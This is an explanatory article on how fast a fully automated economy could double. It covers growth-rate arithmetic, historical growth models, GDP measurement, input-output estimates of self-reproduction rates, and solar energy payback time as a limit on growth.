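# Economic doubling times under an energy constraint: how power supply and infrastructure limit very fast growth

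## Growth rates, doubling times and what is being doubled

An economy's doubling time is how long its yearly output takes to double. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, estimates is a doubling every 20 to 30 years. Some forecasters expect much shorter doubling times under full automation, meaning that machines can do all the work needed to produce goods, including more machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts the doubling time of such an economy at roughly one year.

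Most economists expect much slower growth. In the fullest expert survey on growth to 2100 that Davidson (2021) found for *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, every respondent thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. The survey's organisers showed respondents growth figures for the twentieth century only and did not mention AI. Part of the gap between the two camps is a disagreement about technology, and part comes from expressing growth rates differently or measuring the growth of different things.

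### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Suppose a quantity starts at Q₀ and grows at a constant continuous rate g. After t years it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ e^(gt).

It has doubled when e^(gt) = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g.

The starting size has dropped out, so a village and a continent growing at the same rate double in the same time.

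Statistical offices mostly publish a different number, the percentage by which output rose over a year. If that annual rate is p, then 1 + p = e^g, so g = ln(1 + p). For small p the two rates are nearly equal, and dividing 70 by the annual percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years (the "rule of 70"). At 3% the rule gives 23.3 years and the exact formula 23.4. The rule is much less accurate at high rates. An economy that grows by 100% a year doubles in one year, but the rule gives 0.7 years.

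Confusing continuous rates with ordinary annual rates also causes large errors when growth is fast. At a continuous rate of 0.59 per year, the economy is about 80% larger after a year, rather than 59%, because growth compounds throughout the year. It doubles in 1.2 years, compared with 1.5 years at ordinary growth of 59% a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the longer series of posts behind Binder's essay, gives its results as continuous rates. Its rate of 0.8 per year, a doubling in 10 months, is equivalent to ordinary growth of about 123% a year.

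| Ordinary annual growth | Continuous rate g (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Rule of 70 (years) | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.030 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.405 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 58 |
| 80% | 0.588 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 357 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1,024 |

Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year, ten times the recent rate. Binder's estimate is near the bottom of the table, where the economy grows several hundredfold or more in ten years.

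### What each doubling adds

The world's power plants, factories and roads are what remains of everything people have built so far. Doubling that stock means building as much again. If output has always grown at rate g and is now Q per year, total past output is Q/g, and so is output over the next doubling time. The world would therefore also produce as much during the next doubling, which takes 23 years at 3% growth, as in all of history up to now.

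Suppose 3% of the stock wears out each year. An economy growing at 3% a year must then build about 6% of its stock annually, half of it as replacement. An economy that doubles every year must build about 103%, some 17 times as much from the same starting stock. Its capacity to build must also double every year. If the industry made the same net addition each year, the stock would grow by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third.

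### Steady, accelerating and levelling growth

All of this assumes a constant growth rate, but real rates drift. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) sets out the main possibilities for a population N with growth rate a, so that dN/dt = aN. If a is constant, growth is exponential. If crowding lowers a as N rises, growth is logistic and N levels off at a ceiling. The paper also considers a species that communicates and cooperates, so that larger numbers make each member more productive. Then a rises with N, and growth is hyperbolic, with N going to infinity at a finite date.

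Three quantities each start at 1 and take 20 years to reach 2. The table gives the year in which each reaches a given size.

| Type of growth | Formula | Reaches 2 | Reaches 4 | Reaches 8 | Reaches 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(t/20) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Hyperbolic | 40 / (40 − t) | 20 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10 | 10 / (1 + 9e^(−0.0405t)) | 20 | 44 | 88 | never |

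With noisy data, an observer in year 20 would have trouble telling which curve she was on.

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. The typical error was about 7%, and the fit put the date of infinite population at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. They gave the day as Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, as von Foerster's birthday fell on the 13th. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, said the equation's projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to fail around 1993. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Cohen attributes the difference to people choosing to have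 fewer children. The fit could not have predicted that change, because it contained no information about why the growth rate had been rising.

World output has a similar history. *Hyperbolic growth* uses the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates to list its successive doubling times, which fall from 1,000 years (ending in the year 1000) to 600, 200, 100 and 40, and reach a minimum of 15 years between 1960 and 1975 before lengthening again. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation and fitted it to output data going back to 10,000 BCE. His central estimate is that the growth rate rises with the 0.55 power of output, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by nearly half. When the fitted equation is extrapolated, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. Roodman does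 not believe in the infinity, which "collides with the laws of physics", but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up enormously or collapse. However, growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run accelerating trend, as AI Impacts points out in *Historical economic growth trends*.

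Binder's one-year figure is a constant exponential rate, calculated from present-day production methods with technology held fixed. It does not depend on this acceleration, so the failure of a hyperbolic forecast is not evidence against it.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few very long stretches of steady exponential growth with jumps between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this model to world output over the last two million years. His preferred version, in the May 2000 revision, has three modes and a parameter for how abruptly each takes over from the last. The doubling times are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. A simpler version, which adds up exponentials, needs four of them, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Both versions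 have an average error under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola.

Hanson then asked what another jump would look like. In his preferred version, each new mode was about 150 to 240 times faster than the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the mode before hunting. Dividing 6.3 years by factors of that size gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson called this estimate remarkably precise, but the precision comes from having only three ratios, one of which concerns animal brains rather than economic output. The simpler version has four ratios, which give a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The total squared errors of the two versions differ by just 8.5%, so the data hardly favour a fortnight over four years. Hanson's own figure also varied. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range from one month to four years, and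 in the abstract of another version of the paper he wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

The data are also thin, with 54 points covering two million years and only two before 10,000 BCE. DeLong inferred early output from population figures that are themselves rough. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's work, growth may have been more or less constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* finds that early population grew exponentially with a doubling time of around 2,100 years, more than twice Hanson's figure for farmers' output. One participant in the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubted that elaborate statistics on such data were better than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

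Roodman's more basic objection is that Hanson's equations, taken literally, imply that the growth processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors but were too small to notice. The industrial mode with a 6.3-year doubling time has also not yet appeared. In Hanson's preferred fit it becomes dominant in 2020, but by Roodman's figures world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, longer than the roughly 15 years Hanson saw when he wrote.

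Growth has sped up by a large factor at least twice, so there is still a precedent for growth faster than 3% a year. But a range of doubling times from days to four years is too wide to be of much use in predicting how fast a future economy might grow.

### Money value and physical quantity

The world-output figures above are in inflation-adjusted money. Binder measures physical output in tonnes of steel, numbers of machines and kilowatt-hours. At 3% growth a year, the choice of measure makes a modest difference. But when some goods double every year and become far cheaper as they do, the two measures can give very different growth rates.

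Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and real GDP is meant to capture only changes in quantity. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) explains that the growth of real consumption is the average of the growth rates of all goods, each weighted by its share of spending, and that real GDP inherits the properties of that average. Suppose the output of factory goods doubles every year, a continuous rate of 0.69, while the supply of nursing, teaching and live music stays the same. As long as people spend 20% of their money on factory goods, real GDP grows at 0.14 per year and doubles in five years. If factory goods become so cheap that they take only 2% of spending, real GDP grows at 0.014 per year and takes 50 years to double, even though factory output still doubles every year.

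Growth measured at fixed prices depends on which year's prices are used. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that American growth in 1998 was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computers caused most of the difference, because their output was growing rapidly and the much higher computer prices of 1970 made that growth dominate the total. In 1996 the US Commerce Department had replaced fixed prices with a chain index, which updates the weights every period.

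The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) illustrates the change with an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Computer output rises by 10% a year, while orange output stays constant. The chain index grows at a steady 5%. If the two goods start with equal shares, growth at first-year prices also begins at 5% but rises towards 10% as computer output grows. The chain index is the more sensible measure, but it gives less and less weight to a good whose price falls faster than its quantity rises. According to *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, the cost of a transistor has fallen by a factor of about a trillion since 1960. The transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices but are nearly worthless at recent prices, so real GDP mostly tracks the goods whose production has changed least.

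Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion of GDP, or the reverse. Binder avoids GDP for a related reason, which is that an industrial boom of this kind would upend the prices used to convert physical output into GDP. Physical output is also hard to total, because adding steel to electric motors requires weights. In the steady state that Binder calculates, every industry grows at the same rate, so any set of weights gives the same overall growth rate. While the mix of industries is still changing, different weights can give different rates.

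Different measures of economic and AI growth already have very different doubling times. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports estimates that US AI computing capacity has been growing by more than 200% a year, which means it at least triples each year and doubles in under eight months. Spending on that capacity, about $250 billion a year, has grown more slowly because each dollar buys more capacity as chips improve. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of AI performance by about two-thirds a year, which is equivalent to another tripling of capacity. American energy use, by contrast, grew by about 2% a year over most of the last four centuries, doubling every 35 years. A claim that "the economy" or "AI" will double in a year is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which quantity will double.

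### Power, energy and the size of world energy use

People often mix up watts and watt-hours. The watt measures power, the rate at which energy flows. A watt-hour is the amount of energy delivered by one watt in one hour. A 1,000-watt heater running for three hours uses 3,000 watt-hours, or 3 kilowatt-hours. Larger amounts of power are measured in gigawatts (a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor) and terawatts (a trillion watts).

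The same distinction applies to power plants. Capacity is the power a plant can deliver, in watts, and generation is the energy it delivers over time, in watt-hours. A gigawatt of capacity running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year generates 8.76 terawatt-hours. A gigawatt of solar panels generates 2.19 terawatt-hours if nights, clouds and winter reduce its average output to a quarter of capacity. Doubling capacity by adding solar panels therefore less than doubles generation if the existing plants run most of the time.

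Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, or around 2,200 watts per person. This amounts to some 158,000 terawatt-hours a year, counting fuel for heating and transport as well as electricity. If energy use grew by 3% in a year, the increase would equal the output of 540 one-gigawatt plants running continuously. Doubling it within a year would take 18,000 such plants, about 49 a day, or solar panels with four times the plants' total capacity. Ten doublings would raise energy use to 18,000 terawatts, roughly a seventh of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

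An economy can slow the growth of its energy use by using less energy per unit of output. If output grows at a continuous rate g and energy per unit of output falls at rate e, energy use grows at g − e. When g is 0.03 per year and e is 0.02, output doubles every 23 years and energy use every 69. The same improvement makes little difference in an economy that doubles every year. Energy use then grows at 0.67 per year instead of 0.69, and its doubling time rises from 12 months to a little over 12.

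## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

The argument for a doubling time of about a year starts from what limits growth today. An economy can use its output to build more machines and factories, but it cannot manufacture the workers to run them. In the standard textbook model, output is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where K is capital (equipment and structures), L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is about one-third. If capital doubles and the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%. Building extra factories soon stops being worthwhile. As Binder notes, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes on replacing worn-out capital.

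In a fully automated economy, factories can make robots and the computers that control them, so the workforce can double along with everything else. Output then doubles too, and can go into building the next doubling. Growth can continue without further inventions, but only as fast as capital can reproduce itself.

Full automation is a large assumption. Binder expects it to follow from AI that can do all human cognitive work, because an AI that could do any remote job could also control a robot. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that machines under competent control can already do skilled physical work. But industry still depends heavily on people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026, estimates the share of spending on a product that goes to capital rather than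 labour across its whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without human help. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

### A two-industry example

The maximum self-reproduction rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. It is also called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

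A simple model economy has two industries, machine-making and energy. Robots count as machines, and nothing wears out. Making 1 unit of machines a year requires a stock of 1 unit of machines and uses 0.2 units of energy a year. Supplying 1 unit of energy a year requires a stock of 2 units of machines.

If the economy makes M machines a year, the machine-makers need M machines of their own and 0.2M of energy. The energy industry needs 2 × 0.2M = 0.4M machines to supply it. The total stock is therefore 1.4M. Every new machine joins the stock, so the stock grows at

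g = M / 1.4M = 0.71 per year,

and doubles in just under a year. If 5% of machines wore out each year, the rate would fall by 0.05, to 0.66.

If a unit of energy requires 5 units of machines instead of 2, the energy industry needs as many machines as the machine-makers, the total stock is 2M, and g falls to 0.50. The doubling time rises to 1.4 years, although machine-making has not changed. Even if the machine-makers needed no equipment, the energy industry would limit growth to 1.0 per year.

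These rates apply only when machines are divided between the industries in the right proportions, which are 5 to 2 in the first case and equal in the second. An economy with different proportions has to shift towards those proportions before it can grow at the maximum rate.

### From two industries to 398

Real economies have hundreds of industries that buy from one another, and input-output tables record those purchases. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

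*The AI Industrial Explosion* combines the tables with data on each industry's capital. Let x be a list of every industry's yearly output. Three matrices describe what production requires:

- A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
- B gives the equipment and structures that it must hold per dollar of yearly output.
- D gives the goods that it needs each year to replace worn-out capital, again per dollar of output.

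If c is consumption and there is no foreign trade, all output has to go to one of four uses:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c.

To find the maximum rate, set c to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate, so that x = v e^(gt), where v is a fixed mix of industries. Substituting this gives

(I − A − D)v = gBv, or (I − A − D)⁻¹Bv = (1/g)v,

where I is the identity matrix. This is an eigenvalue problem. It asks for a mix of industries that the matrix on the left merely scales up or down, leaving the proportions unchanged. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest such scaling factor belongs to a mix in which every industry has positive output. The maximum growth rate is 1 divided by that factor.

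In the two-industry example, the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0.2, 0.4). Its largest eigenvalue is 1.4, so g is again 1/1.4. The eigenvalue is the capital behind each unit of net yearly output, including the capital of all suppliers.

Binder uses US data for 2017. The purchase tables cover 398 industries, and separate government tables give the value, composition and wear of their capital. He adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on, which raises the total stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The entries are in dollars, but the growth rate doesn't depend on the prices used. If steel doubled in price, each tonne would cost buyers twice as much and earn the mills twice as much, and these changes would cancel in the eigenvalue. The dollar figures can still mislead where an industry sells a mixture of very different goods.

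### Results for the US and other rich countries

The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours a week the equipment runs. The table gives *The AI Industrial Explosion*'s continuous growth rates per year at four levels of use. Each row adds a further cost to those above it. "Full production" means that no machines sit idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means that machines run around the clock, as in wartime, except for normal maintenance stops.

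| Costs included | Current use | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing added | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Depletion added | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags added | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all costs (years) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. He assumes that a $30,000 robot, working almost constantly, does the physical work of about four full-time employees. An eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and runs enough AI to replace about 130 workers. At emergency use, the cost of the robots and servers reduces the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79.

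The effect is small because most of the capital is in things other than robots and data centres. In the fastest-growing mix, robots make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction rises from 4.7% today to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to a year and a half. That drop of about 40% in the growth rate seems significant, although Binder's August 2026 essay describes it as insignificant.

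To account for depletion, the calculation doubles the capital that mining and drilling need per unit of output. Finally, it adds average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which brings the growth rate to 0.59. An economy powered by solar panels or nuclear plants at projected 2030 costs would grow at only 0.45 to 0.50, even before those delays. All these rates assume full reinvestment. If half of output is consumed, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months.

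American data might be unusually favourable, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures Binder considers distorted, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average is 0.54, the same as the American figure on these tables, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.3 years. Rich countries share much of their technology, so the comparison is a better test of errors in the American data than of the method.

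### Changing the production methods

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap and interest rates high. The third part of Binder's series examines how fast such an economy could grow with methods that companies use now or have used before.

Some capital exists only for human workers, including offices, driver's cabs and the computer systems that run payrolls. Removing it, along with services such as human resources, gives a rate of 0.88 per year at emergency use. This rate allows for construction lags but assumes that builders match the fastest times on record and never wait for a permit.

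Three further changes are less certain:

- Average plants could become more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant, and Binder treats about a third of the spread between plants as something AI could close.
- Equipment could be cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so nearly all of the machine's working life comes when its output hardly matters.
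- Factories could use more labour and less machinery, since robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage.

All four changes together give 1.28 to 1.41 per year.

Old input-output tables also imply faster growth. The free-labour growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies saved labour by installing more machinery per unit of output. Once labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little equipment may be the better design. Binder found 97 industries with products he could compare across the decades, and let each use the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combined with the first three changes, this gives a growth rate of 1.69 to 1.84 per year. His central range is 1 to 2 per year, or doubling times of about four to eight months.

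The slower estimates have better support. If older methods are used only for the products that Binder could compare most reliably in physical units, and the only other change is removing capital and services for humans, the rate is 1.12 and the doubling time is just over seven months. The faster results rely on the AI model Claude's estimates of how much cheaper and less durable each kind of equipment could be made, and no measurements support those estimates. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of depletion after changing the methods.

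### Estimates from factories and robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time by simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. Their first method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022 American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital (the note prints billions, which doesn't affect the ratio). At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already has. If new capital were used as soon as it was made, growth would compound continuously at 48% per year and the stock would double in 1.4 years.

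The two-year figure ignores human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less. Unlike Binder's tables, their method leaves out the power plants, mines and roads that factories depend on.

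Their second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot. If factory owners normally spread the cost of a building over ten years, but robot numbers must double in one, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Building the factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if possible at all. These corrections lengthen the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in robot-making brings it back to about a year. Forethought's note gives this method less weight, and at one point concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years, rather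 than months or decades."

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same payback reasoning without the factory corrections. It starts from a $50,000 salary and a robot whose work is worth five times that each year, and suggests that the robot population might double in months. That doubling time is a poor guide to the growth of the whole economy. Binder's robots pay for themselves in six weeks, yet his economy takes about a year to double, because robots are a small part of the capital it has to reproduce. The payback time also depends on human wages, which would fall as robots multiplied.

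Both works expect growth to speed up as technology improves. Forethought's note uses the way costs have fallen with experience in other industries to estimate that robot numbers would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. It bases its upper limit on animals. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, which shows that complex things can copy themselves quickly. But an industrial economy also has to build steel mills and, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, get planning approval.

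### Diminishing returns and the knife edge

In the textbook formula, full automation means setting α to 1. Output is then proportional to capital, and growth continues at a constant rate. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects that this result sits on a "knife edge". Growth from accumulating capital eventually fades if α is slightly below 1, and output becomes infinite at a finite date if α is slightly above 1. Hammond was criticising earlier models of AI and growth, some of which rely on AI researchers producing enough new ideas to offset diminishing returns. Binder's calculation assumes no new ideas, so it depends even more directly on output being proportional to capital.

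How much this matters depends on how far α is from 1. Suppose capital initially grows at a rate of 0.70 per year, all output is reinvested and nothing wears out. The growth rate is then 0.70 × K^(α−1), where K is capital relative to its starting level.

| α | Growth rate after 3 doublings of capital | Growth rate after 10 doublings | Years to complete 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 10 |
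| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 33 |

At 0.95, the economy still grows a thousandfold in 12 years. Its growth would eventually slow, but that hardly affects a forecast for the first decade. At 0.70, the objection is much more serious, although capital still grows eightfold in a little over four years.

α should be close to 1 at first, because a second factory with the same machines, robots, materials and power as the first should produce as much. Returns diminish when some inputs grow more slowly than others. In Hammond's example of Qatar, an almost unlimited supply of migrants keeps the value of an extra worker low, but labour there has grown much faster than other inputs. In Binder's economy, everything that factories make grows together. The supply of land, ore and sunlight does not grow with it, so diminishing returns should set in as those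 become scarce.

In *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, Growiec replies more generally that steady exponential growth needs a knife-edge condition in any growth model, so the condition is no reason to reject a particular model. A forecast of 2% growth forever needs such a condition too. But Growiec also concludes that steady growth paths are fragile, which is a reason not to expect any constant growth rate to last.

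Hammond also doubts that there would be enough demand. A pizzeria that keeps expanding eventually runs out of people who want pizza. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, he expects that profits would collapse and investment would go to waste, as in China's ghost cities. Binder replies that companies and countries would reinvest to keep up with their rivals. The input-output calculation cannot settle this disagreement because it only gives the fastest growth that is physically possible, regardless of what the owners of the machines would want.

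### Whether average industry data describe a robot economy

Input-output tables work best for modest changes. Leontief's steel forecast was for five years ahead, when the economy still resembled the one he had measured. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now, and the calculation assumes that the additional plants would perform like the average existing plant. They might do worse if good sites or specialised parts ran short, or better if manufacturers learned from producing more.

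The capital data are also coarse. Purchases are available for all 398 industries, but capital stocks are available for only about 70 broader groups, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* assigns each industry the capital intensity of its group. As a result, an industry that needs unusually expensive equipment can look average.

Much of the speed comes from running equipment for more hours. For factories, Binder relies on a government survey of how much plants could produce in an emergency. The survey does not cover construction or mining, so for those he starts from current hours, which are about 40 a week in construction. More intensive use should also wear machines out faster. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 per year at emergency use and 0.09 at continuous use. However, official depreciation figures overstate how much capital the economy would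 need to replace, because they include obsolescence, which would not occur with technology held fixed.

None of these problems seems large enough to raise the doubling time from one year to ten. For a tenfold error, most of heavy industry would have to need several times as much capital per unit of output as the official tables record. A twofold error is much more plausible.

### Chips and complex machinery

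Averages could hide one product whose output is very hard to increase. One candidate is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the Dutch company ASML can make about 65 a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. In an economy that doubles every year, a customer ordering 18 months ahead would need 2.8 times as many machines as it could use today.

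A shortage of skilled workers is another constraint. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that this shortage makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone could deliver more than 10³⁶ computing operations in total by 2034, though they consider a significant expansion plausible.

Both analyses describe a world that has not reached full automation. The EUV argument assumes AI that can do all the engineering and planning but has no humanoid robots, and the bottleneck Negele and colleagues describe is a shortage of skilled workers, which full automation would end. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* applies the same reasoning to complex equipment in general. For example, a large part of the price of an MRI scanner comes from the specialised equipment needed to make its magnet. That equipment is expensive because building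 it takes a lot of skilled labour and manufacturers sell only a few units. If skilled labour were free, much of that cost would disappear.

Chips are also a small part of the economy Binder describes, so that economy could put many times more capital into making them without growing much more slowly. It could also fall back on older chip designs that do not require EUV machines, though it would then need more chips and electricity for the same work. But production can be slow to expand even when it takes a small share of spending. If the number of one essential machine could not double each year, extra spending on everything else would not make up for the shortage.

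How much computing each AI worker needs is also very uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second to match a human brain, from a plausible range that spans a factor of 10,000. The tenfold cost test covers only part of that range. If an AI worker needed a hundred times the central estimate, data centres would take up far more of the capital stock, and chip production could well determine how fast the economy doubles. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, they would close that gap in around four years.

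## Energy payback time as a limit on the growth rate

Building a power plant takes energy to mine the ore, melt the steel and assemble the parts. To expand its energy supply, an economy has to use part of its current supply to build new plants. The faster the supply grows, the larger that share becomes, and at some growth rate no energy is left for anything else.

An energy system's payback time is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as its construction used. A solar panel that took 400 kilowatt-hours to make and delivers 400 a year has a payback time of one year.

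### From payback time to a maximum growth rate

Suppose a fleet of solar panels delivers E kilowatt-hours a year and grows at a continuous rate g, and each panel has a payback time of τ years. The fleet is then adding panels fast enough to raise its yearly output by gE. Making those panels takes τ times as much energy, or gτE a year. The fleet therefore spends a fraction gτ of its output on its own growth and has 1 − gτ left for everything else. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so

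g ≤ 1/τ.

The shortest possible doubling time is ln 2 × τ, or about 0.69τ, where τ is the energy payback time. It is shorter than τ because a new panel starts supplying energy to make more panels immediately, long before it has generated as much energy as was used to make it.

Solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That was 30% more than in 2024, and solar generation has been doubling about every three years. Growth of 30% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of about 26% a year. If a panel takes a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, building new panels uses about 26% of solar output, or 730 terawatt-hours, and leaves about 2,050. This energy use is easy to miss because it is only about 2% of the world's electricity, and panel factories can draw on every kind of power plant.

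A fleet of the same panels that doubled every year would use 69% of its output to make new panels. At a continuous growth rate of 0.95 per year, it would have 5% left for other uses. At 1.0 it would have none, even though the fleet would nearly triple in size every year.

| Payback time (years) | Share of output used at 30% annual growth | Share used when doubling every year | Shortest possible doubling time |
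|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 7% | 25 days |
| 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 4 months |
| 1.0 | 26% | 69% | 8 months |
| 1.6 | 42% | over 100% | 13 months |
| 3.4 | 89% | over 100% | 2.4 years |

The bound applies to a fleet that supplies its own energy. A small solar industry can grow faster than its payback time allows by using power from coal or gas plants, but only until it becomes a large part of the energy supply.

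### What today's solar panels take to build

Published energy payback times for large solar plants range from 1.2 to 5.3 years. Binder's figure for modern silicon panels at large sites is about a year. With a payback time of 5.3 years, expanding a fleet by 30% a year would take 1.4 times the energy the fleet produces. The upper end of the range is therefore hard to reconcile with solar power's recent growth, unless the industry has been a net consumer of energy.

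Part of the spread comes from how payback time is defined. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024), a fact sheet from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, measures payback in primary energy, which counts electricity as the fuel that other power plants would have burned to produce it. Suppose a panel takes 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 200 of furnace heat to make, and delivers 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. If a power plant burns three units of fuel per unit of electricity, making the panel takes 500 kilowatt-hours of primary energy and the panel saves 600 a year, so the payback time is ten months. In an economy with no fuel to burn, the furnaces would need electricity too. If they needed 200 kilowatt-hours, the payback time would be a year and a half.

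Energy payback time also depends on sunlight. pv magazine's *IEA-PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment of PV Systems* (2024) describes the fact sheet's standard case as a European rooftop that receives 1,331 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a year. A sunny site receives about 1,750, which shortens the payback time by roughly a quarter.

Older studies also describe factories that have since changed. In the pv magazine article *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026), Matthias Stucki, who manages the programme's life-cycle work, says the most notable change since the 2020 inventory was in the silicon supply chain. Manufacturers now recycle more of their own silicon, for example. *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) lists the new data but does not calculate a payback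 time. Turning silicon wafers into cells takes 17 to 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity per square metre, which a panel on the standard European roof would generate in about a month. Purifying the silicon, growing the crystals and making the glass and frame take additional energy. The electricity figure for cell-making is not new, since it comes from a study of 2018 manufacturing costs.

An energy payback time for the panel alone understates that of the whole solar installation, which also includes an inverter, wiring, mounting and other parts. In Stucki's example of a rooftop system, these other parts account for 37% of greenhouse gas emissions, though emissions are an imperfect proxy for energy use.

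### Energy return on investment and energy cannibalism

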